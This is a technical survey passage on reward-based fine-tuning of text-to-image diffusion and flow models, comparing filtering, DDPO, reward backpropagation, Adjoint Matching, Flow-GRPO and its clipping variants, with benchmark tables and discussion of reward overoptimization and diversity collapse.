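Part of the case for policy gradients in 2023 was that RWR for diffusion models seemed to lack a proper theoretical justification. Anil, Nagaraj and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rejection Sampling Based Fine Tuning Secretly Performs PPO* that filtering has its own justification, and that it limits exactly the divergence that DPOK could only bound.

The argument is short. Suppose a filter accepts output y with probability a(y). The accepted outputs have the distribution π₀(y)a(y)/Z. The KL-regularized optimum for a reward r̂ is π₀(y)exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z, and the two are the same if

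r̂(y) = β log a(y).

Filtering therefore samples from the solution of a KL-regularized problem in which a reshaped reward replaces the original. The KL term applies to final images, and filtering doesn't require computing a likelihood. If the filter keeps the best of M images, it accepts an image at percentile F with probability F^(M−1), and the reshaped reward is β(M − 1) log F. This reward separates bad images from average ones much more than it separates average ones from the best. Because it depends only on percentile and cannot exceed zero, raising the score of an image that already ranks first adds nothing.

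The title overstates the theorem, which links filtering to the objective that developers often optimize with PPO, not to PPO's clipped updates. Any reweighting of the base model solves some KL-regularized problem, so the result does not show that filtering makes the best use of the original reward. The theorem also describes the filtered data, which a model trained on them with the denoising loss fits only approximately.

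A limit on final images has an advantage over DPOK's penalty, which is summed over steps. Each path starts from random noise that training cannot change. With a penalty on every step, the optimal policy improves the paths from each starting noise separately but can't make promising starting points more frequent, so the final images do not follow the exponentially weighted distribution q. Filtering, by contrast, can discard an entire path, including its starting noise.

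In a longer version, *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared filtering with DDPO on Stable Diffusion 2. The reward was VQAScore, a model's estimate of how well an image matches its prompt, scaled here from 0 to 100. They kept the best 10 of 100 images per prompt for GenAI-Bench and the best of 4 for T2I-CompBench++.

| Method | GenAI-Bench score | Images generated | T2I-CompBench++ score | Images generated |
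|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.9 | – | 69.2 | – |
| DDPO | 65.7 | 16,000 | 69.1 | 25,600 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 70.5 | 160,000 | 75.9 | 22,400 |
| Partial filtering | 71.9 | 160,000 | 76.2 | 22,400 |

On GenAI-Bench, filtering used ten times as many images as DDPO. In the other, fairer comparison, filtering gained almost seven points with slightly fewer images than DDPO, which gained nothing. Even on GenAI-Bench, keeping the best of four from only 6,400 images raised the score by about three points.

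This reverses the 2023 ranking, and the most plausible explanation is the number of prompts. Black and colleagues used 45 animals, so 50,000 scored images gave them about 1,100 per animal. In the 2026 comparison, DDPO had 10 images for each of the 1,600 prompts in GenAI-Bench and fewer than 5 for each of the 5,600 training prompts in T2I-CompBench++. With so few images per prompt, a running average is a poor baseline and the random nudges have little chance to average out. Filtering, by contrast, always compares images generated for the same prompt.

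Anil and colleagues tried to improve DDPO's results. With looser clipping, its reward rose briefly, then collapsed after about 150 steps. Adding a KL penalty prevented the collapse, and using a separate baseline for each prompt made training smoother, but neither produced more than a modest gain. They did not report a run with many more images per prompt, which would have tested the explanation directly. VQAScore was both the training reward and the evaluation metric, so the scores can't be used to tell whether either method exploited its flaws.

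Partial filtering keeps the same high-reward images but trains the model only on the earlier, noisier denoising steps and leaves the rest to the base model. In the best version, the fine-tuned model handles the first three quarters of the steps. Later steps are harder to learn, and by then the image's score is largely settled. The remaining variance in VQAScore fell from 0.0193 at the start to 0.0019 with a quarter of the steps left.

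The reverse arrangement supports this account. A model fine-tuned on the best of 100 images per prompt raised the GenAI-Bench score from 66.3 to 67.1 when used for only the last quarter of the steps. Using it for the first three quarters raised the score to 71.8, slightly above the 71.2 from using it throughout.

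## Backpropagating the reward into an image model

Reward backpropagation trains an image model with the reward model's gradient. It needs far fewer images than DDPO, but the image model can learn to exploit a flawed reward model within a short training run.

### From the score back to the weights

In each training step, the image model turns random noise x_T into an image x₀ over T denoising steps, and the reward model scores the image. Backpropagation then carries the gradient of the score, ∂r/∂x₀, through the denoising steps to the image model's weights θ.

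If step t computes x_{t−1} = f_t(x_t; θ), and J_s is the matrix of derivatives of x_{s−1} with respect to x_s, the gradient is

dr/dθ = Σ_t (∂r/∂x₀) J₁ J₂ ⋯ J_{t−1} (∂f_t/∂θ).

For a 512 × 512 colour image, ∂r/∂x₀ contains 786,432 numbers, whereas a policy gradient uses a single score. Suppose the reward is a linear function of d pixel values with gradient g, and a policy gradient estimates g by adding Gaussian noise to an image and comparing its score with the average. Each estimate is correct on average, but the expected squared length of its error is d + 1 times the squared length of g. Averaging the estimates from about d images makes the error about as small as g, while backpropagation finds g exactly from one image. Real policy gradients need far fewer images because they adjust shared weights instead of separate pixels, and DDPO learns from tens of thousands of images.

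Memory is the main practical obstacle. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate that training Stable Diffusion on a single denoising step takes about 20 gigabytes, so backpropagating through 50 steps would take about a terabyte. Training only a small LoRA adapter halves the memory needed. Adding gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, reduces it to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubles the computation per training step.

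### Why text models can't do the same

Sampled tokens break this chain of derivatives because they change in jumps. The expected reward still changes smoothly, but calculating it directly means summing over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token outputs.

Policy gradients avoid the problem by differentiating log-probabilities instead of tokens. A trainer can also approximate the missing derivative by giving the reward model a blend of the token vectors, such as 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. The blend varies smoothly, but it doesn't correspond to any actual text, and the reward model wasn't trained to score it. A *straight-through* estimator scores the real token but calculates the gradient as if the output had been the blend. This gradient is biased, and the errors can build up over a long answer because each token affects all the later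 ones.

Another approach represents text as continuous vectors. In their survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) describe Diffusion-LM, which denoises Gaussian vectors into word vectors and so allows control by gradients. The model must still convert these vectors into words at the end. Newer masked diffusion models such as LLaDA predict many tokens in parallel, but those tokens are again discrete.

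### DRaFT and the length of the chain

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) applied reward backpropagation to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its method, DRaFT, trains a LoRA adapter and generates each image in 50 steps. The full version passes the gradient back through all 50 steps, while DRaFT-K passes it back through only the last K.

Stopping backpropagation early ignores most of the model's influence on the image, but it worked much better. The table shows scores on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. HPSv2 was also the training reward, and every trained model received 10,000 updates.

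| Method | Mean HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.270 |
| DRaFT-50 (full backpropagation) | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.347 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

The likely reason is the product of J matrices in the formula. If each backward step enlarged the gradient by 10%, 49 steps would make it about 107 times larger. Clark and colleagues found that gradients did grow sharply with K. Capping the gradients at a very low value helped DRaFT-50 substantially but didn't close the gap. DRaFT-1 trained almost identically with caps from 0.001 to 1,000.

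For K above 30, the gradient was nearly at right angles to that of DRaFT-1. Yet DRaFT-1 raised the reward quickly, and a small step at right angles to the true gradient should barely change the reward. This suggests that the gradients for K above 30 were mostly noise, although the experiment doesn't establish that.

DRaFT-1 can change more than an image's fine details because all the denoising steps share the same adapter. When Clark and colleagues turned on the trained adapter for only the last few steps, the images hardly changed. The adapter had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference.

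ReFL, an earlier method, also backpropagates through one step. *ImageReward* (2023) introduced it along with a reward model trained on 137,000 expert comparisons. ReFL stops at a random point late in the denoising process, predicts the finished image in one step and scores that prediction. DRaFT always finishes the image before scoring it, so the reward model doesn't have to score a blurry prediction.

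DRaFT-LV, the low-variance version, computes additional gradients from each finished image. It adds a little noise to the image, denoises it in one step and backpropagates the new score, then repeats this with different noise. Two repetitions added about 10% to the computation and made training about twice as fast as with DRaFT-1 or ReFL.

### Comparisons with DDPO, re-ranking and prompt engineering

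Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT directly with DDPO, using the aesthetic score and the 45 animal prompts from the original DDPO experiments. DDPO scored 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries, in a rerun by its developers that fixed a bug in their original aesthetic reward. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized the same reward more than 200 times faster. A full DRaFT run of this kind generated 8,000 images and took about an hour and a half on four Google TPUs.

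They also tested two ways of raising the reward without training. One was prompt engineering. They tried many wordings and kept the one with the highest aesthetic score, a request for "a stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal in golden light. This requires no extra computation at generation time, but the model is then always prompted for an oil painting.

DRaFT-LV reached a higher HPSv2 score than best-of-16 re-ranking of the base model's images. If a prompt's scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and training can go well beyond that. Training also makes up for its initial compute fairly soon, since the large DRaFT runs generated 160,000 images, as many as best-of-16 needs to return 10,000. Each training image does take more compute, because of the backward pass.

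Best-of-16 can only return images that the base model already produces, so it is much less able to exploit the reward model, an advantage that the HPSv2 score doesn't measure.

### AlignProp and the disagreement about K

Prabhudesai and colleagues developed a similar method, AlignProp, for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared it with DDPO and RWR on prompts outside the training set, after 100 epochs of training with each reward.

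| Method | Aesthetic score, new animals | HPSv2 score × 10, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.64 | 2.86 |
| RWR | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 3.32 |

The AlignProp paper describes its method as 25 times as data-efficient as DDPO. On the same four GPUs, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score of 2.8 on the paper's scale, and DDPO took about 23 hours. But the base model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts, so these times cover only a small early gain. The final scores and human ratings are better evidence. People preferred AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's in 82% of comparisons, and its match to the prompt in 64%.

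Full backpropagation failed here too. Within two epochs, the model was producing the same image for every prompt. To prevent this, AlignProp chooses K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. This gave an HPSv2 score of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for K = 10 and 2.91 for K = 1.

That ranking contradicts DRaFT's, where K = 1 beat K = 10. DRaFT-1 eventually scored 3.47 on the same scale, above AlignProp's best result, so a model trained by backpropagating through one step can score above 2.91. AlignProp's one-step run may have needed more updates or a different learning rate. The only finding the two studies share is that always backpropagating through the whole chain works badly.

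### Collapse, and attempts to prevent it

With the aesthetic reward, DRaFT's images improved at first, then became nearly identical but still scored highly. Models trained on human preference scores drew elaborate images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing, and training for large JPEG files produced an octopus with more than eight arms. Clark and colleagues also exploited a classifier on purpose by training the model to draw a mouse that the classifier would label a cat. The model kept the mouse's shape and gave it cat-like textures.

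To measure how much of a gain is specific to one reward model, "Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards" trains an image model on one model of human preferences, PickScore, and tests it on another, HPSv2. The HPSv2 score rose by 0.018, compared with 0.077 when DRaFT-1 trained on HPSv2 directly. Part of that difference is expected, because the two reward models measure somewhat different preferences. Changing the training prompts instead of the reward model preserved about 80% of the gain.

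Clark and colleagues trained models on HPSv2 and used their PickScore to test three ways of limiting overoptimization: early stopping, a KL penalty applied only at the last denoising step, and adapter scaling. Adapter scaling multiplies the trained adapter by a number below 1, which moves the weights partway back to the base model's.

Adapter scaling worked best, and it lets a developer choose the strength after training, whereas each KL setting requires a new run. But the KL penalty was applied to only one step out of 50, which is a weak test of KL penalties in general. The evaluation is also imperfect, because PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned from OpenCLIP-H and may share flaws.

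Randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor did not prevent the collapse in diversity. Rewarding differences between images in the same batch made the images more varied but lowered their aesthetic scores and left some overly stylized.

Mixing rewards gave more useful results. A model trained on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the base model followed less than half the time. This model still needed its adapter scaled to 75% to reduce overfitting. Developers can also train a separate adapter for each reward, then add the adapters together in any proportion without further training.

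### Adjoint Matching: choosing the target first

Early stopping and adapter scaling limit the damage, but neither defines the distribution of images the model should produce. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) targets the KL-regularized optimum q, which multiplies each image's base probability by exp(r/β), and derives a training method that reaches it.

The difficulty is the one that affects DPOK's penalty: training can't make promising starting noises more frequent. For a given x_T, the best policy under such a penalty produces image x₀ with probability

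p₀(x₀|x_T) exp(r(x₀)/β) / Z(x_T),

where p₀ is the base model's distribution and Z(x_T) is the average of exp(r/β) over the images that the base model can reach from x_T. Averaging over starting noises gives q only if Z is the same for all of them. Suppose that half of them always lead to an image with a reward of 0 and the other half to one with a reward of 1. At β = 1, q would produce the better image 73% of the time. But if the sampler adds no noise along the way, each starting point has only one possible image, and the penalized optimum stays at 50%.

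Domingo-Enrich and colleagues solve this by adding so much noise early in the process that the final image no longer depends on x_T. For a standard flow model, with t running from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, the variance of the added noise per unit of time is

σ² = 2(1 − t)/t.

The noise schedule is 18 at t = 0.1, 2 at t = 0.5 and 0.22 at t = 0.9. They prove that training must use this schedule for the model to produce q under any sampling schedule. After training, the model can generate images without added noise.

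The method then generates images with the current model and calculates the reward gradient at each finished image. It carries that gradient back through the *base* model's steps, which gives a vector g_t at every step. Finally, it trains the network's velocity v, the direction in which it moves the noisy image, by least squares towards

v = v₀ + σ² g_t/2,

where v₀ is the base model's velocity. Training treats g_t as a fixed target, so the weight update doesn't have to pass through the whole chain. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that g_t is generally not the true gradient along the path. It leaves out some expensive terms that cancel on average at the optimum, so the optimum is unchanged.

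Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested this on their own flow model. They used ImageReward as the training reward and gave every method about the same training time. In the table, λ is the weight on the reward, equivalent to 1/β. Diversity is the average difference between images generated for the same prompt.

| Method | HPSv2 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9 | 18.15 | 56.5 |
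| ReFL | 23.1 | 19.07 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 24.4 | 19.37 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 24.1 | 19.45 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 23.3 | 19.57 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 24.5 | 19.76 | 37.2 |

DRaFT-1 lost 52% of the base model's diversity, while Adjoint Matching lost 34% at about the same HPSv2 score. Some loss is inevitable, because q itself gives high-scoring images more probability. Stopping DRaFT-1 earlier gave a worse trade-off between score and diversity than lowering λ.

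The advantage over DRaFT-40, which backpropagates through 40 steps, is much smaller, and the difference in diversity is within the margin of error. Truncation may therefore explain much of DRaFT-1's loss of diversity. The comparison also leaves out adapter scaling, the remedy that Clark and colleagues found most effective.

### Larger models in 2026

Recent image models are too large for a trainer to store a full denoising chain. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) generate the image without recording gradients, then rerun a few selected steps with gradients switched on. A flow model's image is its starting noise plus the sum of the moves made at each step. Their simplest version treats each selected move as a direct contribution to the final image and ignores its effect on later moves. This removes the product of J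 matrices, so the gradient cannot explode, and the reward model still scores the actual finished image.

Wang and colleagues trained three models, including the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev, on a newer version of HPSv2. With 300 updates of 64 images each, the simplest version of their method raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.302 to 0.408, and their best variant reached 0.413. The older methods scored slightly lower, at 0.393 for ReFL and 0.390 for DRaFT-LV. ReFL also beat DRaFT-LV on the other two models, so DRaFT-LV's advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not carry over. On GenEval, a separate test of whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions, DRaFT-LV beat ReFL by 68.3% to 65.9%. The best new variant reached 69.9%, up from 63.3% for the base model. They did not measure diversity or include a policy gradient in these comparisons.

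Backpropagating through the denoising chain takes even more compute in video models, because every step processes many frames. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* includes work on generators that need only a few denoising steps, with a reward model that scores the compressed representation instead of the decoded frames.

McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) compared their method directly with a policy gradient in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and used Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to the denoising steps of flow models, as the baseline. Their method generates two slightly different images from the same starting noise and scores both, without differentiating the reward. It then pushes every denoising step in the direction from the worse image to the better one, by an amount that depends on the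 difference in reward.

Two of the tested versions used the exact reward gradient. One replaced the difference between the images with the gradient at the finished image and used that direction for every step. The other backpropagated the gradient through the sampling chain. The table shows scores on a separate test of how well images match their prompts.

| Update | After 200 epochs | Highest score |
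|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| Difference between two images | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| Exact reward gradient, same for every step | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| Exact gradient through the sampling chain | 66.7 | 68.8 |

Using the reward's exact gradient for every pixel worked no better than comparing two images, and backpropagating that gradient through the sampling chain worked worse than Flow-GRPO. These results count against the explanation that policy gradients are slow only because they get one number per image. Much of Flow-GRPO's disadvantage seems to come from reinforcing unrelated random noise at each step. A better sampler alone accounted for about half of the new method's lead at 200 epochs.

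However, the last row used a long chain without truncation, which had already failed in 2023, so it does not test DRaFT-1 or ReFL. A rough comparison across studies is more favourable to backpropagation. Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of 23.4 on this model after about 860,000 images, while the simplest method from Wang and colleagues reached the same score after 16,000, even though it trained on a different reward. The prompts differed, and only Wang and colleagues used guidance, which raises scores by itself, so the true advantage could be much smaller than these roughly 50-fold figures suggest.

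At equal reward, McAllister and colleagues' method and Flow-GRPO lost diversity about equally fast, but only Flow-GRPO developed grid-like artifacts during long training. Their method needs only a comparison between two images, so it also works when the reward has no derivative. In one run, a researcher took the place of the reward model and chose the better image in each of 3,200 pairs over about four hours, which visibly improved the model's pictures.

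## Four training rules compared on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Most earlier comparisons on Stable Diffusion changed both the update rule and the supply of training images, so they could not isolate the effect of the rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Flow-GRPO* by training the 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with four rules that all used the same number of sampled images per prompt. They also tested how well a KL penalty preserves image quality during policy-gradient training.

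### Adding randomness to a flow model

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a flow model. Its original training mixes a real image x₀ with Gaussian noise x₁:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁.

Here t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, the reverse of the convention in Adjoint Matching. The network learns by least squares to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from the mixture x_t. Many pairs of image and noise can produce the same mixture, so the network's prediction v is the average of their velocities. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves from x_t to x_t − Δv, where Δ is a small step in t.

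After the sampler draws the starting noise, the remaining steps are deterministic. GRPO makes the steps that led to good images more probable and the others less probable, but a deterministic step has only one possible result, so there are no probabilities to adjust.

Liu and colleagues therefore use a sampler that adds noise at every step:

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δv − Δ(σ_t²/2t)n + σ_t√Δ ε.

Here n = x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image, ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and σ_t controls how much of it the sampler adds. The last two terms replace a little of the old noise with fresh noise. For example, suppose the only possible image is a single pixel with value 0, so x_t is noise with variance t². Removing some of the old noise lowers the variance by about σ_t²Δ, and adding fresh noise raises it by the same amount.

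With small steps, the noisy and deterministic samplers have the same *marginals*, meaning the same distribution of x_t at every noise level. But each step of the noisy sampler is a Gaussian draw, as in DDPO, so GRPO can treat denoising steps as it treats tokens.

The noise schedule is σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7. When a was 0.1, the reward rose slowly because the model explored too little. Raising a from 0.7 to 1.0 didn't help further, and adding much more noise ruined the images and made training fail. Adjoint Matching's schedule has the same shape but about four times the variance, which it needs to make the final image independent of the starting noise. With Flow-GRPO's weaker noise, the best policy under a KL penalty only approximates the exponentially weighted distribution q.

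Liu and colleagues also used only 10 sampling steps during training, although the finished model uses 40. The ten-step images are noisy, with blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO works as long as the better images in each group can be identified. The change made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Reducing the steps further, to 5, gave no consistent additional gain.

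Developers usually switch the added noise off after training. The noisy and deterministic samplers match for the base model, but they are no longer guaranteed to match after fine-tuning. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on the resulting difference in reward and reports that it narrowed during training. In one DDPO run, the ImageReward score rose from 0.32 to 1.03 with the noisy sampler and to 0.92 with the deterministic one, so about 85% of the gain carried over.

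### One group of images, four updates

The comparison used two rewards. One was PickScore, and the other was GenEval, which uses an object detector to check each image. For each prompt, every method sampled a group of images, 24 in Flow-GRPO's standard settings, and then applied one of four rules:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained on the image with the highest reward.
- Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trained on all the images, weighted by a softmax of their rewards.
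- DPO trained on the best and worst images as a pair.
- GRPO trained on all the images, with positive weights for those above the group's average and negative weights for those below it.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) learns from pairs of outputs in which one is preferred. It starts from the KL-regularized optimum, q = π₀ exp(r/β)/Z. Solving this for the reward gives r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring output y⁺ to output y⁻ is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. The unknown Z cancels in that difference, so the policy can learn from the preferences directly by minimizing

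−log sigmoid(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]).

Each update makes the preferred output more probable and the other less so, and the updates get smaller as the gap between the two grows. In this experiment, the reward determined each pair, and errors in the predicted velocity replaced the log-probabilities.

The table shows the weight each rule would give to four images with rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The softmax temperature is set to 1, and the DPO weights are for its first update, without the factor β.

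| Rule | Reward 0 | Reward 0.25 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RWR | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| DPO | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| GRPO | −1.18 | −0.51 | 0.17 | 1.52 |

Liu and colleagues tested offline and online versions of the first three rules. The offline versions always sampled from the base model, while the online versions updated the sampling model every 40 steps. GRPO beat all of them by a wide margin on both rewards, and online DPO came second. DPO and fine-tuning on the best image improved as training continued, but RWR did not, which matches its poor results against DDPO in 2023.

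RWR may have failed partly because it weights the images too evenly. At a temperature of 1, the best image gets less than three times the weight of the worst, so RWR mostly trains the model to imitate its own average output. A lower temperature would bring RWR closer to training on the best image alone, which did help.

This comparison is better controlled than the 2023 ones, but the methods still differed in more than the update rule. Flow-GRPO normally samples from the latest policy in every iteration, while even the online versions of the other methods used samples up to 40 steps old. GRPO also trained on every image in the group, at up to ten denoising steps each, while fine-tuning used one image and DPO used two, so the amount of training differed even when the number of sampled images was the same.

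The short sampler may also have hurt the supervised rules. If all four rules trained on the same noisy ten-step images, fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce their blur, while GRPO used the images only to compare them with each other. Liu and colleagues describe only one instance of tuning for the methods other than GRPO, a search over β for online DPO, where very small values could make training collapse.

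The curves also show only the reward. They are good evidence that GRPO raised it most for a given number of images in this setup, but they don't show which method best preserved the base model at equal reward.

### Image quality with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues measured preservation only for GRPO, on three training tasks. In the third task, the model had to generate signs with specified text, and the reward depended on how many characters were wrong. They calculated DeQA and ImageReward on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts separate from the training tasks. In the next table, DeQA is a model's rating of image quality that is sensitive to distortion and damaged texture.

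| Training | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 (from 0.63) | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 (from 0.59) | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 (from 21.72) | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

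On the GenEval and text tasks, the penalty preserved nearly all the image quality and lowered accuracy by at most one point. A detector can count four giraffes correctly in an ugly picture, so these rewards don't favor attractive pictures.

With PickScore, quality held up even without the penalty, but diversity collapsed. The model produced nearly the same image, in a single style, from different starting noise. The penalty prevented this. The quality scores didn't reflect the collapse because they are computed on one image at a time. They also overlap with PickScore in what they reward. The evidence for the collapse is a set of example images, so it doesn't show how much diversity the penalty preserved. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which covers reward-based training for both flow and diffusion models, provides a more informative test by plotting reward against measured diversity.

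Researchers had already seen such a collapse with DDPO. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) trained a face generator on an aesthetic score. The mean score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new faces clustered around the base model's highest-scoring one. They attribute the loss of variety to overoptimizing the early, noisy steps, which determine an image's overall structure.

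The penalized GenEval model also did well on tasks outside its training set. It scored 0.90 on object types it had not seen in training, compared with the base model's 0.64. After training on two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

### Why the penalty did more than early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that, in language models, a KL penalty affects the true reward much as early stopping does. Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their image-model runs, where the penalty slowed training but eventually allowed the same task score with much better images.

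Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL from the base model, while Liu and colleagues compared them at about the same task score. If the penalty yields more proxy reward per nat of KL, as it did for Gao and colleagues, the penalized policy moves less from the base model to reach any given score.

Moving less from the base model hurts while the true reward is still rising with distance, but helps once the reward has begun to fall. The base model's images are already good, and the GenEval reward does nothing to improve their quality, so almost any large movement is likely to reduce it. Both findings could therefore be correct. Testing this would require comparing image quality at equal KL, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

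The penalty itself also works differently in a flow model. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the KL divergence at each step is

1.6Δ · ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v − v₀‖²,

where v₀ is the base model's predicted velocity. The same change in velocity costs 81 times as much at t = 0.1, near the finished image, as at t = 0.9, near pure noise. The penalty therefore protects fine detail much more strongly than layout, which is useful when the task is to put the right objects in the right places. This may help explain the GenEval result, but not the preserved diversity on PickScore, which depends heavily on the early steps.

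Comparing only the final models may exaggerate the penalty's benefit. GenEval scores cannot exceed 1, so a policy close to that ceiling can keep drifting while its score barely changes. A somewhat earlier checkpoint of the unpenalized run might have produced much better images at nearly the same score.

A penalty tied permanently to the base model can also limit improvement. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), GARDO concentrates the penalty on images whose reward is uncertain, gradually updates the reference model, and rewards diversity within each batch.

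### GRPO-Guard: repairing the clipping

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined PPO's clipping as a possible cause of overoptimization. Clipping is supposed to stop updates for good images once the probability ratio ρ is too high, and for bad images once it is too low.

Let D be the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of a denoising step. Because both are Gaussian with the same variance, log ρ is normally distributed over the old policy's samples, with mean −D and standard deviation √(2D). The average of ρ is still 1, but a few very large values account for much of it, and a typical value is below 1. The share of samples with ρ above 1 is 46% when D is 0.02 nats, 31% at 0.5 and 2% at 8.

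As the policy changes, the upper clipping limit stops fewer of the updates that favour good images. Wang and colleagues counted clipped samples in Flow-GRPO and found none above the upper limit. Many were below the lower limit, almost all of them at the last denoising step measured.

The average of log ρ is −D for any pair of distributions, including distributions over tokens, so the problem also applies to text, although the paper presents it as a difference between images and text. It is probably worse for images because a denoising step changes thousands of numbers at once, and small shifts in each add up to a large D.

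GRPO-Guard subtracts the bias from log ρ and rescales the result so that one clipping margin suits every step. It also reduces the difference in gradient size between steps from about 20-fold in Flow-GRPO to about 2.5-fold. The next table compares GRPO with and without these changes, and neither version uses a KL penalty. The quality score averages the scores from three models of human preference and equals 1 for the base model. The runs on FLUX.1-dev used DanceGRPO, a method closely related to Flow-GRPO.

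| Model and reward | Task score, GRPO | Task score, GRPO-Guard | Quality, GRPO | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

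Quality was higher every time at nearly equal task scores, so faulty clipping does contribute to overoptimization. It is not the only cause, because quality on the first task still fell 11% below the base model's. On that task, the ImageReward score ended below the base model's with GRPO-Guard but above it with Liu and colleagues' KL penalty. The two studies used different prompts and neither compared the two remedies directly, but these results give little reason to drop the penalty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping cannot correct a flawed reward model.

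### Flow-DPPO: limiting the divergence itself

Even an unbiased ratio is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, because it depends on the noise in a single sample. At D = 0.5, log ρ has a standard deviation of 1, so two samples from the same pair of policies can easily fall on opposite sides of a clipping limit. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, avoid the ratio's noise by calculating D exactly. They use the same formula as DPOK's penalty, but apply it to the old and new policies instead of the fine-tuned and base models. Training already computes both policies' predictions, so the calculation adds almost no cost. (Language models have no equally cheap formula, because an exact KL requires a sum over the whole vocabulary.)

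Flow-DPPO blocks an update only if D is above a threshold and the update would move the policy further from the old one. When Ping and colleagues also blocked updates that would move the policy back toward the old one, training collapsed.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 was trained on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, and tested on unrelated prompts with HPSv2. Some runs used CPS, a sampler that adds less excess noise than Flow-GRPO's.

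| Method | GenEval2 (%) | KL from base per step (thousandths) | HPSv2, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.4 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 2.34 | 0.206 |
| Flow-GRPO with CPS | 74.8 | 2.41 | 0.220 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 2.05 | 0.214 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 1.16 | 0.253 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 84.1 | 1.60 | 0.246 |

GRPO-Guard had the highest task score, but Flow-DPPO moved about half as far from the base model and did better on unrelated prompts. Changing only Flow-GRPO's sampler added 18 points, while replacing its clipping added 22. A poor result for Flow-GRPO can therefore come from its sampler as much as from its update rule.

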